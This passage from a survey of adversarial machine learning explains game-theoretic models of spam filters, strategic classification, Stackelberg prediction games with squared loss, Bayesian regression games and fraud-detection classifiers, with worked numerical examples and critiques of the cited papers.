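**Worst-case loss.** The senders' loss is the learner's with the sign reversed. The two losses cannot both be convex unless they are linear, so Theorem 1 does not apply. The problem still becomes simpler, because the senders' task can be solved separately for each message by finding the permitted change that increases the learner's loss most. If the learner uses the hinge loss, the result is the SVM for invariances, a known method that trains on the worst permitted version of each item. The model makes an odd assumption about legitimate mail, since honest senders in the table accept a penalty to make their messages look slightly more like spam.

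**Linear loss.** The senders' loss is the score itself, so if all messages have the same weight k, the senders lower every score by the same amount, κ = (n k/τ)‖w‖². With the hinge loss, the learner then has no loss on spam with an original score of at least 1 + κ, or on legitimate mail with an original score of at most −(1 − κ). In the example κ is 1.25, so these thresholds are 2.25 and 0.25. The learner's problem has the same form as the SVM with uneven margins, which Li and Shawe-Taylor proposed in 2003 for sorting Chinese documents. As the penalty for changing messages grows, κ approaches zero and the filter approaches an ordinary SVM.

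**Logistic loss.** The senders' loss is log(1 + exp(score)), which is close to zero for a message that the filter would clearly deliver. Its slope is the logistic function of the score, 1/(1 + exp(−score)), so a sender changes a message less as its score falls. In the example, the spam message's score drops by about 1.09 and the legitimate message's by 0.06. This loss seems the most realistic of the three, since few people rewrite legitimate messages to get them past a filter.

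Brückner and Scheffer checked this last property on real messages by counting the words that senders in the model would add or delete. At τ = 4, senders added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and deleted 17.6, compared with 1.4 added and 1.6 deleted for each legitimate message. At τ = 64, spam still had about 16 changes per message and legitimate mail had practically none. The cost function treats both kinds of mail the same. Legitimate mail changes less because honest senders already have what they want, with exceptions such as newsletters that a filter might mistake for spam.

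### Tests on later mail

Brückner and Scheffer tested these filters on the same four email collections as in the 2012 Nash experiments. For each collection, they trained every method 20 times, each time on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000. This gave 80 comparisons for each pair of methods, as in the 2012 tests on later mail. The table shows the number of statistically significant wins and losses for the four game models.

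| Opponent | Stackelberg, logistic | Stackelberg, linear | Stackelberg, worst-case | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 69–6 | 54–6 | 50–8 | 72–0 |
| Logistic regression | 57–5 | 48–6 | 29–0 | 72–0 |
| SVM for invariances | 30–18 | 23–20 | 10–39 | 40–6 |
| Nash | 16–14 | 17–33 | 2–57 | – |
| Stackelberg, worst-case | 48–9 | 46–17 | – | 57–2 |
| Stackelberg, linear | 23–10 | – | 17–46 | 33–17 |
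| Stackelberg, logistic | – | 10–23 | 9–48 | 14–16 |

The logistic version won more often than it lost against every other method. It beat the worst-case version 48 times and lost to it 9 times, which supports the view that senders' goals are not simply the opposite of the learner's.

The case for moving first is much weaker. In 80 comparisons with the Nash filter, the logistic Stackelberg filter won 16 and lost 14, and the other 50 showed no significant difference. The Nash filter had the better record across all six opponents, with 288 wins and 41 losses, while the logistic Stackelberg filter had 243 wins and 62 losses. The comparisons are not independent, because the same 20 trained filters were tested in every period.

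As in the 2012 tests, the senders were not responding to the filters. The tests can therefore show that a filter lasts longer if it allows for change, but they provide little evidence about which player moves first. A fair test of the Stackelberg filter would need senders who could examine the filter before writing their messages.

The results on TREC 2007 fit this interpretation. Most methods performed about equally well, with a slight advantage for three of the game models. The collection covers only about three months of 2007, compared with almost three years for the provider's mail and seven for the mailing lists. Brückner and Scheffer believe that the training and test messages came from nearly the same distribution, so preparing a filter for change would help little.

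As in the 2012 tests, the advantage over ordinary filters shrank as the training sets grew, while the gap in computing time widened. The linear version was the fastest of the game models.

The learner also has to know how much senders lose by changing their messages. Brückner and Scheffer chose the regularisation parameters, which include τ, by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the old messages, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating this for each fifth. But these messages had not yet changed in response to the filter, so the value of τ that works best on them may have little to do with what a spammer would lose by changing messages to evade the filter next year. Brückner and colleagues later found τ hard to estimate even with newer mail.

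### Followers who are not enemies

Honest people also adapt to classifiers. A bank that publishes how it scores loan applications, for example, should expect applicants to improve their scores. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models such cases as a Stackelberg game in which the learner publishes a classifier and each applicant may then change their features before being classified. Applicants weigh the value of being accepted against the effort or money the changes require. The learner wants to classify them correctly according to what they were like before the changes.

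Suppose that people with a credit score of at least 60 repay their loans, and that any applicant would raise their score by up to 10 points to get a loan, for example by moving money between accounts. If the bank sets its threshold at 60, everyone with an original score of 50 or more gets a loan. If it sets the threshold at 70, only those who started with at least 60 get one, and the bank makes no mistakes.

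Unlike the senders in Theorem 1, these applicants change just enough to cross the threshold or change nothing. The bank's solution also costs honest people money. Someone with an original score of 65 deserves the loan and would have received it from a bank that expected no manipulation, but now has to spend money to reach 70. The learner's objective does not include this cost.

Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal classifier when the cost of a change is separable. They define a separable cost as an amount that depends on the new features minus an amount that depends on the applicant's original features, or zero if the difference is negative. The learner then only has to choose a threshold on the first amount, much as the bank chooses a threshold on the score. With arbitrary costs, even finding a roughly optimal classifier is NP-hard.

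The model assumes that changing a feature never changes the outcome being predicted. If applicants raised their scores by paying off debts, some would become better borrowers, and the bank would be wrong to discount the whole improvement.

### Exact solutions for squared loss

Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding (2020), in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, also wanted a model of people who are self-interested without being malicious. Their learner predicts a number, such as a price or a quality score. Each training item has features xᵢ, a true value yᵢ and a value zᵢ that the person supplying the data would like the learner to predict. A wine producer, for example, might want every wine to score at least 8 out of 10. Once the learner has published its weights w, the producer changes the features of each wine to the x′ᵢ that minimises

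(w·x′ᵢ − zᵢ)² + γ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²,

where γ sets how expensive changes are. The learner chooses w to minimise Σ (w·x′ᵢ − yᵢ)².

As in Theorem 1, the producer moves only along w. With squared loss, the equation for the size of the move has an explicit solution. If α = ‖w‖²/γ, the prediction after the change is

(w·xᵢ + αzᵢ)/(1 + α),

a weighted average of what the learner would have predicted and what the producer wants. If α is 1, a wine that would have scored 5 and whose producer wants 8 ends up with 6.5. To give it the correct score of 5, the learner must choose weights that would have given the unaltered wine a score of 2. Larger weights increase α and bring the prediction closer to the producer's wish.

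Squared loss has the odd consequence that if the learner would have given the wine a 9, this producer would try to lower the score towards 8. The learner must also know zᵢ for every training item, which seems feasible when a seller always wants a higher price but less so in general. NeurIPS (2020) accepted the paper, and the published review summary described the results as interesting but included a concern that the setting was fairly narrow.

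Within this setting, though, the learner can find its best commitment exactly. It minimises the sum of squared differences between the weighted averages and the true values, subject to ‖w‖² = γα. The fraction and the equality constraint make this problem non-convex. Bishop and colleagues solved it by bisection. They guessed a value q for the lowest possible loss and checked whether any weights could achieve a lower one. If so, q was too high, and otherwise it was too low or exactly right. Each check halved the range of possible values.

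Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, explain why each check is possible. To ask whether any weights achieve a loss below q, multiply out the fraction and ask whether

‖αz + Xw − (1 + α)y‖² − q(1 + α)²

can be negative while ‖w‖²/γ − α = 0. Here X holds the features of all the items, one item per row, and y and z list their true and desired values. Both expressions are quadratic, and a result known as the S-lemma covers this case. The first expression is never negative where the second is zero exactly when some multiple of the second, added to the first, makes a sum that is never negative anywhere. The learner can therefore search for one number, the multiplier λ, instead of trying every w. The condition on the sum says that a certain matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v, and software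 for semidefinite programmes can check it.

Bisection required solving about 30 of these programmes for each problem in the tests. Wang and colleagues pointed out that q can itself be a variable. The highest q for which a suitable λ exists is the lowest possible loss, so solving one semidefinite programme is enough. They then rotated the coordinates with a spectral decomposition, which splits the large matrix condition into many small ones and gives a second-order cone programme, which software can solve much faster.

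On artificial data with 1,000 items and 2,000 features, bisection took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite programme took 178 and the cone programme took 0.37. Wang and colleagues describe this as a speed-up of more than 20,000 times, but that excludes the 0.41 seconds spent on spectral decomposition. With that time included, the cone method was about 9,700 times as fast as bisection.

They also tested prediction accuracy on 1,599 red wines with 11 measured features. The simulated producers wanted a score of at least 6 in one version and at least 8 in the other. The exact methods had lower average errors than both ridge regression, a standard method that ignores manipulation, and Brückner and Scheffer's earlier approach. But the simulated producers behaved exactly as the learner assumed, as the simulated spammer did in the 2004 experiments.

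For large numbers of features, the spectral decomposition became the slow part. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, removed it with a change of variables:

w̃ = 2w / (√γ(1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1)/(α + 1).

The constraint ‖w‖² = γα becomes ‖w̃‖² + α̃² = 1, so the new variables lie on a sphere of radius 1. The fraction also disappears, because α/(1 + α) equals (1 + α̃)/2 and w/(1 + α) equals √γ w̃/2. The learner now minimises

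‖(α̃/2)z + (√γ/2)Xw̃ − (y − z/2)‖²,

an ordinary sum of squares, over the points on the sphere. With w = (2, 1) and γ = 5, for instance, α is 1, and the new variables are w̃ = (0.89, 0.45) and α̃ = 0. The one point on the sphere with no matching filter is α̃ = 1, which stands for infinitely large weights, when every producer gets exactly the prediction it wants. The method therefore assumes that some finite w is optimal.

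Solvers for this kind of problem only need to multiply the data matrix by vectors, so they can skip its zeros. If the data matrix has N nonzero entries, the time to get within ε of the lowest loss grows roughly in proportion to N/√ε. On dense data with 20,000 items and 10,000 features, the best solver took 6.1 seconds and the cone programme took 114. On data with 5,000 items and 10,000 features, where one entry in 10,000 was nonzero, the best solver took 0.009 seconds and the cone programme took 50.

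The newest solver improves speed by a smaller and less consistent amount. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that alternates between solving a system of linear equations and moving the result back onto the sphere. The matrix in these equations stays the same, so the computer can do most of the work once and reuse it. On very sparse data with 30,000 features and 15,000 items, the method took 0.68 seconds, about half as long as the 2022 solver. With 90,000 items it was slower, taking 9.0 seconds compared with 2.8 for the 2022 solver.

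Their claim that the method always finds the best solution seems to have a gap. It relies on every point that satisfies the first-order conditions, where the loss has no slope along the sphere, being optimal. But suppose the learner's loss is the squared distance to (0.5, 0) and the sphere is a circle. The slope is zero at both (1, 0), the best point, and (−1, 0), the worst. If the method starts at (−1, 0) with its penalty parameter set to 10, it returns to (−1, 0). A random start makes this unlikely, and in tests on real data the losses differed from those of the cone programme by less than 0.01%.

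Wei and colleagues also describe the squared-loss game as NP-hard in general, citing earlier work. Bilevel programmes are NP-hard as a class, but the 2021 reformulation solves this game in polynomial time.

### Following the gradient

Most games have neither a single-level form like Theorem 1's nor an exact solution like the one for squared loss. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) proposed a more general approach for learners with many parameters, such as neural networks. The learner simulates an adversary that improves its attack in small steps, each in the direction that increases the adversary's utility fastest. After T steps, the learner calculates how a small change in its parameters would have affected the final attack, and adjusts them to increase its own utility.

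In one of their examples, simplified here to one dimension, the learner picks a number a and the adversary picks b. The adversary's utility is −3(b − a)², so its best reply is b = a. The learner's utility is −(7a + b²). If the learner treated b as fixed, it would keep lowering a without limit. Because it knows that b will equal a, it maximises −(7a + a²) and picks a = −3.5, for a utility of 12.25.

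The learner's choice depends on how many steps it simulates. With the step size that Naveiro and Ríos Insua use, the simulated adversary starts at 0, and each step covers 60% of the remaining distance to a. A learner that simulated only one step would expect b = 0.6a and choose a = −9.7. A real adversary would then choose b = −9.7, leaving the learner with a utility of about −26. With three simulated steps, the learner would choose a = −4.0, and with the 40 steps used in the paper, the error is negligible.

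The learner can calculate the effect of its parameters in two ways. The forward method updates the effect at every step of the simulated attack. It needs little memory, but its running time grows with the number of features that the adversary can change. The backward method stores all T steps of the attack, which takes more memory, and then works back through them from the end. Its running time hardly depends on the number of features. For a learner with millions of parameters, the backward method is usually the only practical choice, if the stored attack fits in memory.

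Both methods move towards a local optimum, which may not be the global one. They also require that the adversary have a single best reply to each of the learner's choices, and that the adversary's small steps lead to that reply. Above all, the learner must know the adversary's utility function, since it cannot otherwise simulate the attack.

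## 2013 to 2021: a learner unsure of the adversary's aims

The Nash and Stackelberg filters of 2009 to 2012 need an exact figure for the sender's cost of changing a message, which Brückner and colleagues could not estimate reliably. A minimax learner does not need this figure, but its plan is often too pessimistic. Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind the Nash filters, developed a compromise in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (2013). They gave the learner a prior over possible adversaries and treated the contest as a Bayesian game.

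### A private weight for each item

The learner in this game predicts a number instead of a class. Item i has features xᵢ and a true value yᵢ, and the adversary would like the learner to predict zᵢ instead. For spam, yᵢ might be 1 and zᵢ might be 0. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, restate the game with these costs:

- learner: Σ cᵢ (w·x′ᵢ − yᵢ)² + ‖w‖²
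- adversary: Σ kᵢ (w·x′ᵢ − zᵢ)² + Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

As before, w is the learner's list of weights and x′ᵢ is the altered item. The adversary's type is a private list k = (k₁, …, kₙ), where kᵢ measures how much the adversary cares about the prediction for item i compared with keeping the item unchanged. An adversary with a large kᵢ will alter item i heavily, and one with kᵢ = 0 will leave it alone. The learner doesn't know k but has a prior q over the possible lists.

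The learner is unsure only of how much the adversary cares about getting the predictions it wants. It knows what those predictions are for every item, and it knows that both parts of the adversary's cost are squared distances.

Because the adversary knows k and the learner does not, an adversary's strategy is a function σ that gives a set of altered data σ(k) for every possible k. A Bayesian equilibrium is a pair (w\*, σ\*) that meets two conditions:

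- w\* minimises the learner's expected cost over the prior, with σ\* held fixed.
- For (almost) every k, σ\*(k) minimises the cost of an adversary of that type, with w\* held fixed.

If the prior puts all its probability on one list k, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

With squared costs, each type has a single best reply, for which Großhans and colleagues found a formula:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ − [kᵢ(w·xᵢ − zᵢ) / (1 + kᵢ‖w‖²)] w.

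Seven years later, Bishop and colleagues used the same reply for their wine producers, with 1/γ in place of kᵢ, but their learner moves first and knows γ. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, 2025) allows the adversary several equally good replies, but its model is not a Bayesian game.

### Planning for the average adversary

Replacing the prior with its average and solving an ordinary Nash game can work badly, as a small invented example shows. Suppose there is one spam message with one feature, which starts at 1. The true value is 1, the sender wants a prediction of 0, and the learner minimizes 10(wx′ − 1)² + w². Half of all senders don't care about the prediction (k = 0), and the other half care a good deal (k = 4).

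A sender of type k lowers the feature to 1/(1 + kw²). If w is 1, a sender with k = 0 leaves the feature at 1 and a sender with k = 4 lowers it to 0.2, for an average of 0.6. But a sender with the average k of 2 would lower it to 0.33. A learner that assumes every sender has the average k therefore expects much more disguise than it will see on average.

A learner that plans for the average adversary overreacts. It expects heavy disguise from every sender, so it sets w to 1.42 to give a high prediction even when the feature is small. In the Bayesian equilibrium, w is only 0.97. If the senders respond to the filter the learner deploys, its expected cost is 6.48 with w = 1.42 and 4.12 with w = 0.97.

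The difference depends on how spread out the prior is. If every sender had k = 2, the two plans would be the same.

### When there is only one equilibrium

A learner may do badly if it plays its part of one equilibrium while the adversary plays its part of another, as with the newsletter that could be chatty or formal. Großhans and colleagues gave conditions under which the game with squared costs has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium. They assume, among other things, that every kᵢ has a finite average under the prior. Guo and colleagues used variational inequalities to seek a result for other costs, such as the logistic loss, which suits spam filtering better.

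For one player, the idea is simple. Suppose a learner can choose any w between 0 and 1 and has a convex cost f. If the lowest point lies inside the range, the slope there is zero. If it lies at the left end, the slope may be positive, because the learner cannot move further left. One condition covers both cases, and the right end too:

f′(w\*)(w − w\*) ≥ 0 for every allowed w.

In words, every move the learner is allowed to make leads uphill or along the flat.

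For two players, this becomes the inequality that Brückner and colleagues use in their uniqueness proof: T(a\*)·(a − a\*) ≥ 0 for every allowed pair of strategies a. Here a\* is an equilibrium, and T lists the slope of each player's cost with respect to its own choice. In the Bayesian game, the adversary's part of a is the whole function σ, which may cover infinitely many types, so Guo and colleagues average the product over the prior. They prove that the Bayesian equilibria are exactly the solutions of this averaged inequality, as long as each player's cost is convex and smooth in its own choice and each player's set of choices is closed and convex.

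Uniqueness follows much as it did for the Nash game. There is at most one equilibrium if (T(a) − T(b))·(a − b) is positive on average whenever a and b differ, a property called strict monotonicity. An equilibrium is guaranteed to exist if the players' choices are also bounded, or if the slopes oppose very large weights and changes strongly enough.

Strict monotonicity is a demanding condition, even for squared costs. Take the one-feature spam message again, with both players' weights known to be 1. Around a given w and x′, the condition requires

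(x′² + 1)(w² + 1) > (2wx′ − ½)².

This holds at w = x′ = 1, where the two sides are 4 and 2.25, but fails at w = x′ = 1.5, where they are 10.6 and 16. Guo and colleagues present the squared-cost game with no limit on weights or data, but their uniqueness result can apply to such a game only if something keeps both players' choices small. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the example with two types of sender fails it and still has only one equilibrium.

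### Computing the learner's plan

Großhans and colleagues find an equilibrium by fixed-point iteration, which feeds an approximate solution back into the equations until it stops changing. Guo and colleagues call this method heuristic because nobody has shown that it always converges. In their version, a straight-line approximation replaces the adversary's best reply.

They offer two algorithms with guarantees. One works for any prior and moves both players' strategies against their gradients, evaluated slightly ahead of the current point, and pulls the result back a little towards the previous step. If the game is strictly monotone, the choices are bounded and the gradients don't change too abruptly, the strategies converge to the equilibrium. Each step needs averages over the prior, which the learner may have to estimate by random sampling.

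The other algorithm is for a prior with a finite number K of types. The adversary's strategy is then a list of K altered data sets, and the problem has m + mnK unknowns for n items with m features. With 500 messages, 50 features and 10 types, that is 250,050 unknowns. To avoid updating them all at once, the algorithm draws one type at random from the prior at each step and updates only the learner's weights and that type's data. The work per step therefore doesn't grow with K. Under a somewhat stronger form of monotonicity, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps.

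For an adversary with squared costs, Guo and colleagues propose a shortcut. They substitute the formula for the adversary's best reply into the learner's cost and minimise

E[Σ cᵢ ℓ(w·x′ᵢ(w, k), yᵢ)] + ‖w‖²

over w alone, where ℓ is the learner's loss and x′ᵢ(w, k) is type k's reply to w. The learner draws random values of k from the prior and adjusts w step by step with Adam, a standard method for training neural networks.

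Guo and colleagues say that this shortcut computes the Bayesian equilibrium, which seems to be a mistake. In the equilibrium, the learner chooses w while holding the adversary's strategy fixed, whereas in the shortcut it accounts for how the adversary's reply changes with w. The shortcut therefore treats the learner as moving first, and its solution is a Stackelberg commitment under a prior. This commitment generally differs from the Bayesian equilibrium, as the example with two types of sender shows.

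| Learner's plan | Weight w | Feature sent by the k = 4 type | Learner's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium for the average k | 1.42 | 0.11 | 6.48 |
| Bayesian equilibrium | 0.97 | 0.21 | 4.12 |
| Ordinary regression, no adversary | 0.91 | 0.23 | 3.98 |
| Best commitment under the prior | 0.76 | 0.30 | 3.83 |

All four costs assume that senders respond to the filter in use. Ordinary regression does slightly better here than the Bayesian equilibrium. At equilibrium, the learner raises its weight to make up for disguise, and the higher weight gives the second type of sender more reason for disguise. A learner that moves first anticipates this and lowers its weight instead.

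### Tests on Spambase

Großhans and colleagues compared the Bayesian strategy with the Nash strategy, the minimax strategy and ordinary linear regression. Guo and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails whose features are mostly the frequencies of particular words and characters. They compared ridge regression, which ignores the adversary, with the Nash strategy for the average k, the fixed-point method and their own shortcut.

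In each of ten repetitions, the researchers drew 500 emails for training and another 500 for testing. They solved the game separately on each set, took the learner's weights from the training-set solution, and altered the test emails according to the adversary's strategy in the test-set solution. To do this, they drew 500 random values of k from the prior. They repeated the test with Gaussian, gamma and lognormal priors, varying the average and spread of each.

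The shortcut had the lowest prediction error of the four methods. The Nash strategy and ridge regression did fairly well when the prior had a small variance, but had large errors when the variance was large. This fits the two-type example, in which the adversaries differ so much that their average represents neither well. As a rough rule, a learner that can narrow k down to a small range gains little from averaging over a prior on k.

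The shortcut's lead over the fixed-point method is harder to interpret, because the shortcut solves the problem of a learner that moves first. Some of its advantage may come from anticipating the adversary's reply rather than from computing the equilibrium more accurately. Guo and colleagues left their two algorithms with guarantees out of the test because these are meant for other settings. The test used only squared costs, so it did not cover the logistic case that had motivated the theory. The Gaussian prior also allows negative values of k unless they are excluded, and negative values would reward an adversary for moving predictions away from its own target.

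The test also gave the learner a perfect prior, since the adversary's weights came from the same distribution the learner had assumed. A provider would have to come up with its own prior, and would probably get it wrong.

### What a wrong prior costs

The game of the Word and Broad filters gives some idea of the damage. If the share s of skilled spammers is below 1/2, a learner that moves first should run Word just under 2/5 of the time. Otherwise, it should always run Broad. The learner's loss is about 2.2 + 2.6s under the first plan and 3 + s under the second.

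Suppose the learner believes that one spammer in four is skilled, but the true figure is three in four. It loses 4.15 instead of the 3.75 it would have lost with Broad. The opposite mistake also adds 0.4 to the loss, raising it from 2.85 to 3.25. Even the worst error, being certain of the wrong type, adds only 0.8. Believing that s is 0.1 when it is really 0.4 adds nothing, because the learner would make the same choice with either value.

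A mistake about the types themselves can be much worse. Suppose that disguise under the Word filter costs an ordinary spammer 1 instead of 2, and that no spammers are skilled. The ordinary spammer now switches to Disguised when the probability of Word exceeds 1/3, rather than 2/5. A learner that runs Word with probability 0.39 faces only disguised spam and loses 4.78. If it had known the right cost, it would have kept the probability just under 1/3 and lost about 2.33. No prior over the learner's ordinary and skilled types would have revealed the error, because neither type matches the spammer it faces.

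This suggests spreading the prior over more values of the adversary's costs, even if the probabilities become less exact. In the example, a learner that gave some weight to a threshold of 1/3 could lower its probability of Word below 1/3. It would lose at most about 0.13 by doing so if the threshold were actually 2/5.

A learner that moves first can never benefit from a wrong prior, because the right one leads it to the best commitment available. In simultaneous play, a wrong prior can help. In the regression example, suppose that all senders have k = 4. A learner that knows this plays the equilibrium, with w = 1.21, and loses 8.23. A learner that wrongly believes in an even split plays w = 0.97 and, if the senders respond to its actual filter, loses only 7.29, because its mistake has the same effect as committing to a lower weight.

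### Who has to know the prior

In the Bayesian regression game, the adversary knows its own type. It does not see w, but it can deduce w from the equilibrium if it knows the learner's costs and prior. The learner cannot deduce k and has only the prior. The usual justification for the equilibrium therefore assumes that the prior is common knowledge. For example, a spammer would have to know what the provider believes about spammers, and the provider would have to know that the spammer knows it.

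That assumption is strange when the opponent's costs are secret, and it is one reason other researchers gave up on equilibria. A learner that moves first doesn't need it, because the adversary responds to the w it sees, whatever beliefs produced it. Guo and colleagues' shortcut is therefore easier to defend as a plan for a learner that moves first than as a Bayesian equilibrium.

### A classifier for several kinds of attacker

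Most of the earlier games restrict the learner to one family of classifiers, such as linear filters. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) lets the learner choose any possible classifier. Loiseau had already done this with Dritsoula in the network intruder game, but there the learner knew the attacker's rewards, and the attacker kept its reward even when caught.

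In the new game, an item is an attack with probability p and otherwise comes from an ordinary user, who produces item v with probability P₀(v). An attacker has one of m types, and type i has probability pᵢ. An attacker of type i can choose any v, and it gains Uᵢ(v) if the learner misses the attack or loses Dᵢ(v) if the learner catches it. The learner loses whatever the attacker gains and gains whatever the attacker loses. It also loses F(v) for a false alarm on v. Both players know all these quantities, but only the attacker knows its own type.

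As in the 2004 game, the large number of possible classifiers is a problem. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million possible items, and so about 2 to the power of a million classifiers. The learner also has to randomise over them. Roussillon and Loiseau reduce the problem in two steps.

An attacker who sends v cares only about the probability π(v) that the learner flags it, not about which classifier does so. The learner can therefore choose one probability per item instead of choosing among classifiers, which reduces the problem to a million numbers. To apply these probabilities, it draws a number t between 0 and 1 at random and flags v if π(v) is at least t.

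The second step reduces it to one number per type. Suppose the learner wants to keep type i's expected gain from any attack at or below Gᵢ. Sending v gives this type an expected gain of Uᵢ(v) − π(v)[Uᵢ(v) + Dᵢ(v)], so the learner must flag v with a probability of at least

[Uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ] / [Uᵢ(v) + Dᵢ(v)].

Flagging more often than that would only add false alarms. With several types, the learner takes the largest of these probabilities, or zero if they are all negative. The caps G₁, …, Gₘ that the learner chooses therefore determine how often it flags each item.

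Suppose one type of card thief gains the amount of a payment if it goes through and loses nothing if caught. Another type gains the same but loses €100 if caught. The bank decides to cap the first type's expected gain at €100 and the second's at €50.

| Payment | Needed against the first type | Needed against the second type | Probability of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| €200 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
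| €400 | 75% | 70% | 75% |

The second type determines the rule for small payments and the first for large ones.

To choose the caps, the learner minimises its expected loss,

p Σ pᵢGᵢ + (1 − p) Σ P₀(v) F(v) π(v).

Higher caps increase the learner's losses to attackers but reduce false alarms. The learner's overall loss is convex and piecewise linear, so a linear programme can minimise it. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the resulting strategy is the learner's part of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

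### What the proof takes for granted

The proof depends on the game being equivalent to a zero-sum one. This holds because, as with the network intruder, the attacker's choice of v does not affect false alarms. The equilibrium strategy is therefore also a minimax strategy, and the learner would do no better by moving first, as long as its random draws stay secret.

Brückner and Scheffer had objected to this kind of assumption. It is reasonable for card fraud, where the bank has to reimburse what a thief takes, and Roussillon and Loiseau note that the argument still holds if the bank loses only a fixed fraction of that amount. It fits spam less well, because a provider's annoyance at a delivered message has no fixed relation to the spammer's profit.

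In return, the learner gets a guarantee that the regression game doesn't offer. Each type's expected gain stays under its cap even if the attackers play badly or don't know the prior. A wrong prior also does limited harm. If the bank assumed equal numbers of both types of thief, it would expect to lose at most €75 per attack. If all of them turned out to be of the first type, it would lose at most €100. The caps would not be the best ones for the true mix, but they would still hold. But they depend on the payoffs Uᵢ and Dᵢ, so a thief with payoffs that the bank had not considered could gain more.

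The model can also include attackers who follow a fixed pattern, the kind of spammer that would have got past the 2004 filter. Catching them offsets some of the cost of false alarms, so the learner subtracts that benefit from F(v). Roussillon and Loiseau require that the benefit never exceed the cost. The model does not cover attackers who change their pattern without responding to the learner.

### Training on past cases

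The linear programme still has a variable for every possible item and requires P₀, which nobody knows exactly. But the learner has only m caps to find, so it can estimate them from examples. Roussillon and Loiseau draw N labelled cases and minimise the average loss over them instead of the expected loss. The amount of computation depends on N, not on the number of possible items. The learner no longer needs to know P₀, p or the prior, because the sample reflects all three.

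The method uses data in place of a prior, but it must still be given the list of types and what each type would gain or lose from each item in the sample. It also needs labels that identify the type behind each past attack.

The chance that the method misses the exact optimum shrinks exponentially as N grows, though the proof does not give the rate. In unfavourable cases, the only guarantee is that the error falls in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it requires quadrupling N.

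Roussillon and Loiseau observe that strategic attackers make learning easier. For given caps, the rules that the learner randomises over are nested, meaning that any rule that flags an item also flags every item with a higher π. Such a family cannot label two items in all four possible ways, so its VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly a family of classifiers can fit data, is 1. By contrast, if attackers don't respond to the filter, the best classifier could be any function.

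### Card payments

To illustrate the method, Roussillon and Loiseau used 284,807 payments that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. The average payment was €88.35 and the largest was €25,691.16. They used only the amounts, and replaced the real frauds with an attacker who can choose any amount A and gains A if the payment goes through or nothing if caught. Blocking a legitimate payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of its amount.

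With these payoffs, the bank should flag a payment of amount A with probability 1 − G/A, or zero if A is below the cap G. When ℓ was 0.006, the trained rule flagged €700 payments about 90% of the time, which by this formula implies a cap of roughly €70. When ℓ was 0.074, it flagged them about 10% of the time, which implies a cap of roughly €630.

These figures make sense. Raising the cap by €1 costs the bank €1 for every fraud, and saves it ℓ euros on every legitimate payment above the cap. The two balance when the share of legitimate payments above the cap is

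p / [(1 − p)ℓ],

which is about 29% for the lower value of ℓ and 2.3% for the higher one. A bank that hardly minds blocking customers can afford to interfere with more than a quarter of their payments to keep thieves to €70 each.

The simulation has only one type of attacker, so it shows the shape of the classifier but not how uncertainty about the attacker affects it. Roussillon and Loiseau tried several types only on artificial data. They say they chose the payoffs for illustration and are not offering a system ready for a bank to use. A real thief may not know the distribution of other people's payments, and a real detector would use much more than the payment amount.

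### Learning as the attacks arrive

A learner without past data can adjust its caps during play. In each round of the online version of the game, the learner announces its flagging probabilities, and then either an ordinary user or an attacker sends an item. An attacker makes the best response to the current probabilities. The learner then finds out whether the item was an attack and, if so, which type.

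After an attack of type i in round t, the learner lowers the cap Gᵢ by 1/√t, which makes it stricter. After a legitimate item that it might have flagged, it raises the cap responsible by F(v)/[Uᵢ(v) + Dᵢ(v)] times 1/√t. For the card payments, the cap falls by 1/√t after each fraud and rises by ℓ/√t after each legitimate payment above it. These steps cancel out on average when the share of legitimate payments above the cap is p / [(1 − p)ℓ], the same condition as before.

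Roussillon and Loiseau measure success by regret, the learner's total loss minus what it would have lost with the best fixed probabilities. Attackers would have responded differently to those probabilities, and the comparison allows for this. After T rounds, the regret is at most

D²√T/2 + (√T − ½)L².

Here L bounds how strongly one round can affect the learner's choice, and D is the greatest possible distance between two choices. If the learner adjusted the probability for every item separately, D² would equal the number of possible items. If it adjusts only the caps, D depends on the range of each type's possible gains.

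Suppose there are a million rounds and 20 yes-or-no features, an attacker gains at most 20 if missed and nothing if caught, and a false alarm never causes a larger loss than missing an attack that looks the same. The bound for separate probabilities is then about 525 per round, which is useless because no single loss can exceed 20. The bound for the caps is about 0.2 per round. In simulations, the caps also moved towards their best values.

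The learner must find out the truth about every item, including the ones it blocks. A bank can ask the cardholder whether a payment was genuine, but a spam filter that deletes a message usually gets no such answer. Even the bank may have trouble telling which type of thief it has stopped.

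## 2018 to 2026: modelling the adversary without common knowledge

Spammers have good reason to hide what they earn and what they expect a filter to do, but most of the games so far assume that the learner knows both. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that nearly all the work since 2004 makes this assumption, and that it is hard to defend in security.

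They make the same objection to Bayesian games, whose usual equilibrium requires the prior to be common knowledge.

The objection is weaker in games where the learner moves first. As Rios Insua and colleagues acknowledge, only the learner then needs to know the adversary's costs, though these are still hard to estimate.

Adversarial risk analysis, which dates from 2009, drops the assumption of common knowledge and is used to advise only one player, the learner. The learner treats the adversary's decision as uncertain and forecasts it by simulating plausible adversaries, rather than looking for an equilibrium.

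### Simulating the spammer

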